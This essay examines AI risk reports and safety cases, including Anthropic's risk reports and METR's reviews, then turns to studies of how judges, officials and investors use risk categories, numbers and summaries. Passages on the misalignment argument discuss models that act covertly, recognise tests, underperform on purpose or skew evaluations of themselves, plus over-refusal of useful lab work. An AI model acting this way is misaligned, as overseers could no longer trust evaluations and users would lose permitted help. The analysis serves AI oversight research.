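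Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a new risk report every three to six months. The report must cover all the models Anthropic has released, and any internal model that poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must report the evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and judge how much risk remains. It must also discuss whether it thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic must then give an overall assessment and, if it believes the benefits justify the risks, explain why.

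Two of the rules address common faults in such documents. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even when its rivals' models are just as dangerous. It must also disclose important cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described, so readers can compare that report's argument with what happened.

The policy also sets no scale for the level of risk, so two careful readers could take "low" to mean quite different probabilities. Unlike STREAM, it doesn't ask Anthropic to state in advance what would change its conclusion.

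### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment comes closest to a formal safety case and contains eight numbered claims, which serve four functions in the argument.

| What the claims cover | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Ability | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. |
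| Inclination | 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. 3. Severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. 4. The expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for the kind in claim 3. |
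| Coverage | 7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough. 8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low. |

The argument has some redundancy. If the models were better at acting covertly than claim 1 allows, they might still lack harmful goals, and the safeguards might still work. Claim 7 has no such backup, because if Anthropic has overlooked a serious threat, evidence about the other threats doesn't help. Yet the company gives about two pages to claim 7 and twelve to claim 3.

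Anthropic lists four limitations that work as defeaters. The models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. Some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. For most people, news coverage reduced the 186-page report to the conclusion that no pause was needed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that it didn't need to pause its most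 capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

The February report has a broken branch. Filters are an important part of Anthropic's case that ordinary users can't get help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and raised its February assessment of that risk, though to no higher than "low". Someone had to check whether the filters were running to find the gap, because a closer reading of the February argument would not have revealed it.

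### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as METR received it and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so anyone could see what the outside challenge had altered.

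In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organisations might therefore have put the models in different categories despite broadly agreeing about the danger, and an outsider who saw only the categories could easily have thought they disagreed about it.

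METR had seen a private version of the report and other confidential material. It discloses in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means that the public can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusion. Even with access to the evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

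The review of the misalignment section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review limited to the report can find a gap in its reasoning, but it would be unlikely to discover that a filter had been off for months.

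### Nimrod and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems had recently completed for the Nimrod fleet should have identified the danger.

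Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and didn't make clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. The safety case had structure, evidence and an outside reviewer, but none of these helped because nobody was really trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

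AI developers could easily make the same assumption. One of Anthropic's four arguments for claim 3 is that its experience with earlier models suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This is real evidence, but of the same sort as thirty years of safe flights, and it becomes weaker the more a new model differs from earlier ones. Anthropic's warning about sudden changes with scale concerns this problem.

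Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She recommended that analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe. In the troubleshooting example, someone writing a safety case has an incentive to count the 12 refusals as failures and move on, while an analyst looking for danger would start with them.

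Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them short, plain and "home-grown", so that people who knew the aircraft would write them. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a separate risk case arguing that the AI system is dangerous. OpenAI's dissent report follows a similar idea.

Psychology experiments give this reply some support. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed in 1984 that people judged evidence on a disputed question less one-sidedly when told to consider how they would have reacted to the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. Explicit defeaters make the writer do something like considering the opposite result for every claim. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original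 thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. OpenAI may get less from the dissent report than it hopes if it assigns the report to a colleague who privately agrees with the case.

There is much less direct evidence that structured arguments help reviewers find flaws. In a 2010 experiment by Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart, students who read an argument as a diagram remembered more of it than students who read ordinary text, but did not understand it better. The arguments were short, so the result may not apply to engineers reviewing a long safety case. Leveson complained in 2011 that writing about safety cases was mostly opinions and instructions, with little testing of whether the method worked. The main argument for the claim tree is therefore that it makes gaps such as B2 easy to point at. This is plausible, but does not prove that reviewers will notice them.

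### How sure is the argument?

A decision-maker may want a single figure for how far to trust a safety case. Suppose the top claim needs five sub-claims and the writer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the probability could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. With twenty such sub-claims, the range is 0 to 95%, which is too wide to be useful.

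Adding up several lines of evidence for one claim is just as awkward. Anthropic supports claim 3, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", with four lines of evidence. Two of them make it "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". As an invented example, say that each of the stronger lines alone would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, and each of the weaker ones from 50% to 35%. If the four are independent, the combined odds are

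(0.20 / 0.80)² × (0.35 / 0.65)² ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of just under 2%. But if all four depend on one assumption, such as that the model is not hiding its aims from the people who test it, the true figure could be close to 20%. The difference is tenfold, and it comes entirely from a judgement about how much the evidence overlaps.

There is also the chance that the argument contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this can matter more than the risk the argument calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed, and the risk would be 2% if it were. The total is

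0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. Over 90% of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a reader should not take the original 1 in 10,000 at face value.

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and found that the methods could give implausible answers and that their inventors seldom tested them in controlled experiments. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon suggested counting how many of the known defeaters the developer has eliminated. For the troubleshooting tree, the count would be zero out of six (the interval, the refusals, the budget, possible cheating or marking errors, the untested tasks and the missing baseline). But this method counts a wide interval and a meaningless test equally, and it can't include a defeater that nobody has thought of.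 I think a list of the open defeaters, with what it would take to settle each one, is more useful than any of these numbers.

### Reviewers' time and a model's influence on the evidence

Reviewing such a long argument takes time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi began as a sceptic but came to value the reports because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld, though he noted that he would now have another 186 pages to read every so often, nearly all of them new. METR's reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it, and Anthropic may publish a new Risk Report after three months. On that timetable, the public could get a thorough outside review only days before the argument goes out of date. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having reviews finished before its board considers the report.

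A tree lets reviewers concentrate on the branches that matter most to the conclusion, and with each new report they only need to recheck the branches that have changed. A tree can also make the report longer, because every new sub-claim needs its own evidence and caveats. Haddon-Cave listed excessive length and obscure language among the main faults of safety cases in general.

A greater difficulty is that a capable model might influence the evidence about itself. It could behave well because it recognises a test, or underperform on purpose. Developers also increasingly use AI models to write and analyse the tests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 addressed this by claiming that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That reason will no longer hold as models improve, so part of the same argument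 could fail for a later model even if no one made a mistake in it.

Anthropic's policy warns of this problem and, at the threshold for automated research, recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the main findings. The August report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model may well spot errors that people miss, but its approval is weak evidence that it can be trusted, because a model hiding its misalignment would approve too.

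Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, notes that even when the testing software is open to everyone, outsiders usually can't confirm that the developer tested the same system the public uses or that the transcripts are complete. Tang compares this with operating systems, where a digital fingerprint of each component can show that two copies match. A similar check would show readers which model a test result belongs to, but not whether the model behaved naturally. Giving reviewers more access also helps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's.

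### Safety cases as a condition for going ahead

Some people want developers to stop work unless outside auditors find their safety cases convincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this would fail at present because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents. Under so much pressure to let work continue, they would tend to allow it, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also expects such a system to act too late, because blocking a dangerous release does not stop a company's algorithms from being stolen beforehand. He would restrict AI research now and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

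OpenAI's guidelines answer part of the objection about timing, since they apply before and during training as well as at release. Westover's main argument could also support requiring safety cases. If nobody can make a compelling case for a dangerous model, an auditor who held developers to the burden of proof would refuse every such model, which would slow development more than most critics ask. The system would fail in the way he describes only if auditors accepted weak cases. QinetiQ accepted a weak case for the Nimrod. METR declined to accept one in its review of February's report, but it had no power to stop anything.

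## Experiments on how decision-makers use categories, numbers and reports

Westover expects auditors to approve weak safety cases, while Williams and Freund doubt that a warning inside a long risk report would cause as much alarm as a pause would. Hardly anyone has tested these predictions about readers on AI evaluations, but researchers have studied how judges, doctors, officials, investors and restaurant customers respond to categories, numbers and reports.

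These studies differ in whether they measure understanding, trust or action. Understanding is whether readers can correctly state what the evaluator found, for example that the interval around 34% includes the threshold of 40%. Trust is how far they believe the result and the people behind it. Action is what they then do. The AI label experiments showed that a label can raise trust without adding to understanding. Readers can also understand a result without acting on it.

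### Judges and risk categories

Many American judges receive an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, sorted into levels. In Broward County, Florida, a program called COMPAS produces the estimate. Jabri (2019) explains in *Predictive Power at What Cost?* that COMPAS converts a raw score into a rank from 1 to 10, then labels ranks 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". COMPAS estimates almost the same risk for two defendants whose raw scores fall just either side of the line between ranks 4 and 5, but the judge reads "low" for one and "medium" for the other.

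In a 2018 study, the economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants just on either side of a boundary between risk labels. If judges cared only about the underlying risk, the two groups should have fared much the same, but he found that the difference in label affected how the courts treated them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) notes that he also found that longer bail times affect defendants' later outcomes, including whether they reoffend. His comparison is convincing for defendants near a boundary, but it can't show how judges treat those far from one.

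*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, covers the whole range of risk ratings, using more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced. People rated low risk were much less likely to be locked up than similar people had been before, and people rated high risk were much more likely. This is weaker evidence of cause, because other things in the county may have changed over the same period.

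Kentucky introduced its risk levels and its recommendations at different times, so researchers can separate their effects. A court officer added up points from a checklist and phoned the judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The judge heard only the risk level, which was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, while the points and levels stayed the same.

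*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 of these bail decisions. Before the law, 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants didn't have to post money. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The reader in Blackwell's theorem would have ignored the recommendation, since it followed automatically from a risk level the judge could already ask for.

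The law also required judges to consider the levels, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some of the increase could have come from judges using the levels for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. With the other cases accounted for, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common near the line between moderate and high. At the line between low and moderate, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the "low" level itself added 9.9 points to the rate of lenient decisions.

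Albright explains this by arguing that the recommendation protected judges from blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside. With a recommendation, the judge can point to the legislature. The figures fit this explanation, though they don't show what the judges were thinking.

The legislature's choice of cut-off was also a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. The cut-off of 14 points put 90% of cases on the lenient side, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched existing practice.

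### How often judges overrode the tools

After the law, Kentucky judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended against it. They could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. If they had always followed it, the pretrial release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the release rate rose only slightly and the gain faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

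The pattern in Virginia was similar. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders who scored just above and just below the state's cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative got one. Judges used the scores less over time, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

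One reason is that the judges cared about blame, which the score didn't measure. Young people reoffend more often, so they got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they think young people are less to blame. The judges who overrode the score in those cases did not misunderstand it.

Other overrides are harder to defend. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) concluded that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct when they overrode it. A 2022 version adds that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The 90% figure doesn't account for the other aims that Stevenson and Doleac describe.

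Other places have seen little or no effect, or a larger one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), summarising earlier fieldwork, reports that in a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, giving judges the result had little overall influence on their decisions. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) found that in a large Texas county, release increased and detention fell after judges began receiving scores.

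A Kentucky judge had minutes to decide, while a developer's leaders spend weeks on a release decision that many people contribute to, so the leaders should be less likely to react to the wording of a label alone. But people who have time to deliberate still want to avoid blame. "Threshold not reached" is in effect a recommendation to be lenient, and an executive who releases a model under that verdict can cite it if the model causes harm. I expect this part of the Kentucky result to carry over best. The overrides probably carry over too, since the people who apply a frontier safety framework usually work for the company that wrote it and can change it.

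### Words and numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior State Department official told him he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. He described this in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. This is an anecdote about a handful of experts, but they were dealing with a possible war, so they resemble the readers of a risk report more closely than most experimental subjects do.

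The IPCC tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability they thought each one expressed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when the volunteers had the official definitions available. A 2014 follow-up covering 24 countries and 17 languages found the same tendency. Putting the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought people's answers closer to the definitions.

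These studies measured only how members of the public understood isolated sentences. A board member who reads risk reports regularly will probably learn what the company's words mean, if someone has defined them. Anthropic's policy doesn't define "low" or "very low", so its readers, like Kent's colleagues, have to interpret the words themselves.

Words for probability lose information even when they are defined. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events from a forecasting tournament and rounded them into broad categories, including the seven that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The study didn't test whether readers would make better decisions with the original numbers.

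For the firm and the public authority in the safeguard example, the loss depends on where the categories fall. The firm's cut-off was 10% and the authority's was 1%. The lowest three categories on the intelligence scale would lead them to these decisions:

| Category | Probability | Firm | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | Go without the safeguard | Protect |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Can't tell | Protect |
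| Unlikely | 20–45% | Protect | Protect |

"Very unlikely" includes probabilities on both sides of the firm's cut-off. The authority has a worse problem, because its decision changes at 1% and the scale has no category for anything lower. For a rare disaster, the decision may depend on whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and a scale designed for everyday forecasts can't show that difference.

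Friedman's measure probably also understates the harm from rounding such risks. A common accuracy score squares the gap between the stated probability and the correct one. Stating a 0.2% risk as 4.2% therefore gets the same penalty as stating a 50% risk as 54%, since the gap is 4 points in both cases. But the first error would make the authority buy a safeguard it doesn't need, while the second would change neither reader's decision.

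In a 2017 study, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals fictional scenarios that stated the chances of success in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to the situation of executives or officials weighing a severe risk, though the decisions were hypothetical and the scenarios included probabilities that AI evaluators usually can't supply.

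### Admitting uncertainty

Evaluators might leave out an interval because they fear that readers will stop believing the number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total. One experiment ran in a real story on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment, with or without a statement that the true number might be different.

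People noticed the uncertainty when the researchers stated it. A numerical range lowered their trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. This suggests that readers should trust an evaluator who reports "34%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 43%" almost as much as one who reports "34%", and probably more than one who reports "about 34%, though this is uncertain".

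The experiments used official statistics, and few of the participants had any stake in them. Someone who wants to release a model, or to stop its release, may pick whichever end of an interval they prefer. The study didn't measure whether people do this, or what participants did next.

Officials also tend to ignore uncertainty even when they are shown it. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops in which policymakers and development workers saw the results of programme evaluations and revised their expectations. They responded more to good news than to bad, and gave too little weight to the width of the confidence intervals. A regulator with the same habits would hardly distinguish 34 successes in 100 tasks from 136 in 400, although only the first result's confidence interval includes the 40% threshold. An explicit claim such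 as "the true rate could be above the threshold" saves the reader from having to work this out.

### Summary tables

In medicine, the GRADE summary-of-findings table is the closest equivalent of structured evidence that researchers have tested in randomised trials. GRADE is a system for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is, from very low to high. Each row of the table covers one outcome, such as deaths or side effects, and gives the risk with and without the treatment, the number of studies and patients, the certainty rating and the reasons for it.

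Sarah Rosenbaum, Claire Glenton and Andrew Oxman reported two small trials in 2010. In the first, 72 people at a workshop on evidence-based practice received a medical review with or without a table. Those with the table were more likely to agree that the main results were easy to find (68%, compared with 40% of the others). The second trial tested 33 people at a meeting of Cochrane, the organisation that publishes the reviews.

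| | With table (15 people) | Without table (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first question | 93% | 44% |
| Correct answers, second question | 87% | 11% |
| Average time to find key information | 90 seconds | 4 minutes |

The differences are large, but the questions were about figures that were shown in the table and hard to find in the full review. The trial shows that people find a number faster when it is in a table. It didn't test whether they would notice that a number was misleading.

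Newton Opiyo and colleagues randomly assigned about 65 participants at a guideline-writing meeting in Kenya to receive full reviews, reviews with summary-of-findings tables, or a layered format that began with a short summary. The three groups answered the clinical questions about equally well, although the layered-format group found their version clearer and easier to use. Later, Alonso Carrasco-Labra and colleagues compared two versions of the GRADE table in a trial of 290 health professionals and researchers, who understood the redesigned version better. It is therefore not enough for a report to be structured, because two structured tables of the same evidence can differ in how well people understand them.

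The first Cochrane trial gives some support for the card on the troubleshooting test, which displays the interval, the refusals and the blanks where a busy reader can find them. The trial is less relevant to a 186-page risk report or a claim tree, because readers of the tables in these trials did not have to judge an argument in which one weak assumption could undermine the conclusion.

### Officials who read evidence

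A 2016 review led by Jennifer Petkovic found six randomised trials of evidence summaries for health policymakers and managers. The summaries seemed easier to understand than full reviews, but it was unclear whether they led officials to use the evidence more.

One of the larger trials of this kind, by Maureen Dobbins and colleagues, involved 108 Canadian public health departments. One group got access to an online registry of research. A second also received short, targeted messages about relevant findings, and a third got both of these and a specialist who helped staff use research. None of these clearly improved the departments' overall use of evidence in decisions, though the messages led departments to run more of the programmes that the research supported.

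Officials sometimes act on research findings. In an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The research supported a single cheap step that nobody had much reason to oppose.

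Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run themselves, mostly of small changes to letters and other messages. The cities adopted the version they had tested in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent that kind of message. The rate was 67% when it did and 12% when it didn't.

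Delaying a model costs far more than sending a letter, and staff may have strong reasons to resist it, so I take the Brazilian result as a best case. The American result suggests that a finding has more effect when it is used in a step the organisation already takes, such as a release meeting that can't go ahead until somebody has answered each open doubt. A report that isn't part of such a process may have little effect, even if its readers understand it well.

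### When auditors had to say more

For decades, auditors' standard reports used nearly the same words for every company, and investors read them mainly to check that the auditor had found the accounts fair. In 2013, the United Kingdom began requiring auditors of large listed companies to describe the main risks of error they had examined and how they had dealt with them. The United States followed in 2019, requiring auditors to report "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that involved especially difficult judgement.

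The change resembles a move from verdict to structured evidence, and it affected investors with real money at stake. A 2018 study of the British reform by Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear change in how share prices and trading responded to the reports, or in the quality or cost of audits. Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson reached a similar conclusion, which they attributed to investors mostly knowing about the risks already from the companies' announcements and earlier reports.

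In a laboratory experiment, Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and Christopher Wolfe gave non-professional investors an audit report with or without a paragraph on a critical matter. Those who saw the paragraph were more likely to stop considering the company as an investment. Investors reacted less when the company's managers gave the same information in a footnote, or when the auditor added a sentence on how the audit had resolved the matter.

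In an eye-tracking study by Louis-Philippe Sirois, Jean Bédard and Palash Bera, participants were quicker to find the parts of the accounts that the auditor had highlighted, and looked at them longer. When the auditor highlighted several matters, participants paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. Whoever chooses the defeaters in an AI evaluator's report therefore also directs readers' attention. A claim tree that highlights the 12 refusals will get people to look at them, but may also lead people to overlook the untested assumption two lines above.

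The British result applies less directly to outsiders reading a report on an unreleased AI model. Investors can learn about a listed company from many sources, but these outsiders often have no other source, so a fuller report is more likely to give them new information. The developer's own leaders may be more like the investors, because they have probably heard the main findings before the report reaches them. For them, a structured report could still be useful as a record of which doubts they knew about when they decided.

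Jenna Burke and colleagues found that investors reacted little to the new critical audit matters in American audit reports, but that companies changed the footnotes their auditors had referred to. The requirement to publish therefore influenced what companies wrote, an effect that a study of investors alone would have missed.

### Restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that public grades change outcomes comes from Los Angeles County. In January 1998, soon after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, the county began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. A restaurant needed at least 90 points out of 100 for an A and at least 80 for a B.

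*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that after restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows, inspection scores rose and a restaurant's revenue became more sensitive to its hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness also fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, people who favoured simple public grades relied on this study because it seemed to show that displaying a grade could prevent hospital admissions.

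Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result in 2019, using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. The apparent effect of grading on admissions did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading started, so admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high. A return to normal levels would then look like an effect of the grades. When the researchers treated other Southern California counties as if they had changed their grading too, they found the same "effect" there, although none of them had changed it.

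The re-examination undermines the claim about illness, but it doesn't show that customers ignored the grades or that kitchens stayed dirty. Still, the rise in scores is weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than it looks, because the inspectors who gave the scores knew that a restaurant scoring 89 would lose its A. In an earlier study of ten American grading systems, Ho found that a New York restaurant's result at one inspection was a poor predictor of its result at the next.

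Public grades can also change behaviour in unintended ways. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse, according to a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues. An AI developer could respond similarly to a public hazard grade, for instance by training its model to refuse anything that resembles the test, including useful laboratory work.

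Researchers studying restaurant grades had hospital records of thousands of illnesses to count, and still credited the grades with an effect they probably didn't have. The effect of AI grades on severe risks will be harder to measure. Nobody will be able to count catastrophes in the same way, and several years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the grades worked. Anyone who claims an AI grading scheme works will have to rely on intermediate signs, such as better safeguards or higher scores, and the developers and evaluators who produce those signs will know that people are using them as evidence.

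### Choosing between AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how information about the quality of AI systems affects people's decisions to use them. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". The researchers varied the number of lemons and how much participants could see about quality. One group saw nothing, a second saw each system's accuracy, and a third saw accuracy and a data-quality score, which indicated how well the system would cope with new cases.

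Without information, participants used AI too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many. Seeing the accuracy figure didn't change how often they used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons were most common.

Participants who saw both numbers avoided the lemons, so they had understood the information. Yet they delegated only about 58% of the decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating. The researchers suggest that some people may have disliked the remaining risk of an error.

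From this, Erlei and colleagues conclude that light disclosure rules that people can act on may work better than complex, fully detailed reports. Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because even "full" disclosure consisted of two numbers and nobody had to read a detailed report. They also tested full disclosure only where lemons were most common. They point out that average performance there matched that of people who saw one number when lemons were rare, but the two groups differed both in what they saw and in the systems they could choose from. The study is good evidence that one relevant number is better than none, but it does not show whether a long report would have helped or confused people.

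The experiment's participants also faced small, frequent risks and learned the result after each choice. A board deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon gets no such feedback. Using AI too little led to worse results in the experiment, but declining to release a model because of a small chance of disaster may be the right choice.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 Americans labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels differed in eight kinds of information. Each person chose one label from each of 16 pairs, and also rated four labels one at a time.

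Four kinds of information made people more likely to trust and accept the device: approval by a regulator, high accuracy, a check by the patient's own doctor, and the benefit over ordinary care. Each raised the likelihood of trust by 14% to 19% and of acceptance by 13% to 18%. Details about data privacy and how the maker would manage safety problems mattered less.

Patients responded to both verdicts and scores, since a regulator's approval is a verdict and accuracy is a score. They were relatively indifferent to safety management, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that lay readers will look for weak points in a safety argument. Patients also rated the labels as easy to understand, but these ratings reflect only their own opinion of how well they understood them. Because the device didn't exist, the study couldn't show whether the labels people trusted most would have led them to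 better health decisions.

### Officials and executives reading AI evaluations

There appears to be no published experiment in which officials or executives read the same AI evaluation in different forms and then made a decision. The interviews behind Evaluation Cards come closest, but the 12 interviewees described what they wanted from a report, which may differ from what would help them. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that leaders have to reinterpret abstract scores for organisations the tests didn't cover. Leaders given an "11% hallucination rate", for example, don't know 11% of what, or for whom. Schwartz and Waters recommend large trials of how people use AI at work. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment showing that leaders would decide better with evidence from such trials.

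Studies of medical experts suggest that expertise helps people use AI advice well in some cases but not others. Erlei and colleagues cite one in which endoscopists combined an AI's advice with their own judgement sensibly. In another, radiologists made better diagnoses with an AI's help when its prediction was confident, but didn't adjust properly when it was uncertain. Tests for severe AI risks mostly give uncertain results, as Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 did. Doctors also have had far more practice than a developer's board, because they see many patients and often learn who was ill.

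Experience can mislead people about rare events. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some students read the odds of a gamble, while others learned them by trying it repeatedly. The second group behaved as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, partly because many of them had never seen it happen. A developer that has released twenty models without a disaster has also learned about the risk from experience, as the RAF had with the Nimrod. Even a rough written estimate gives its leaders something to weigh against that experience.

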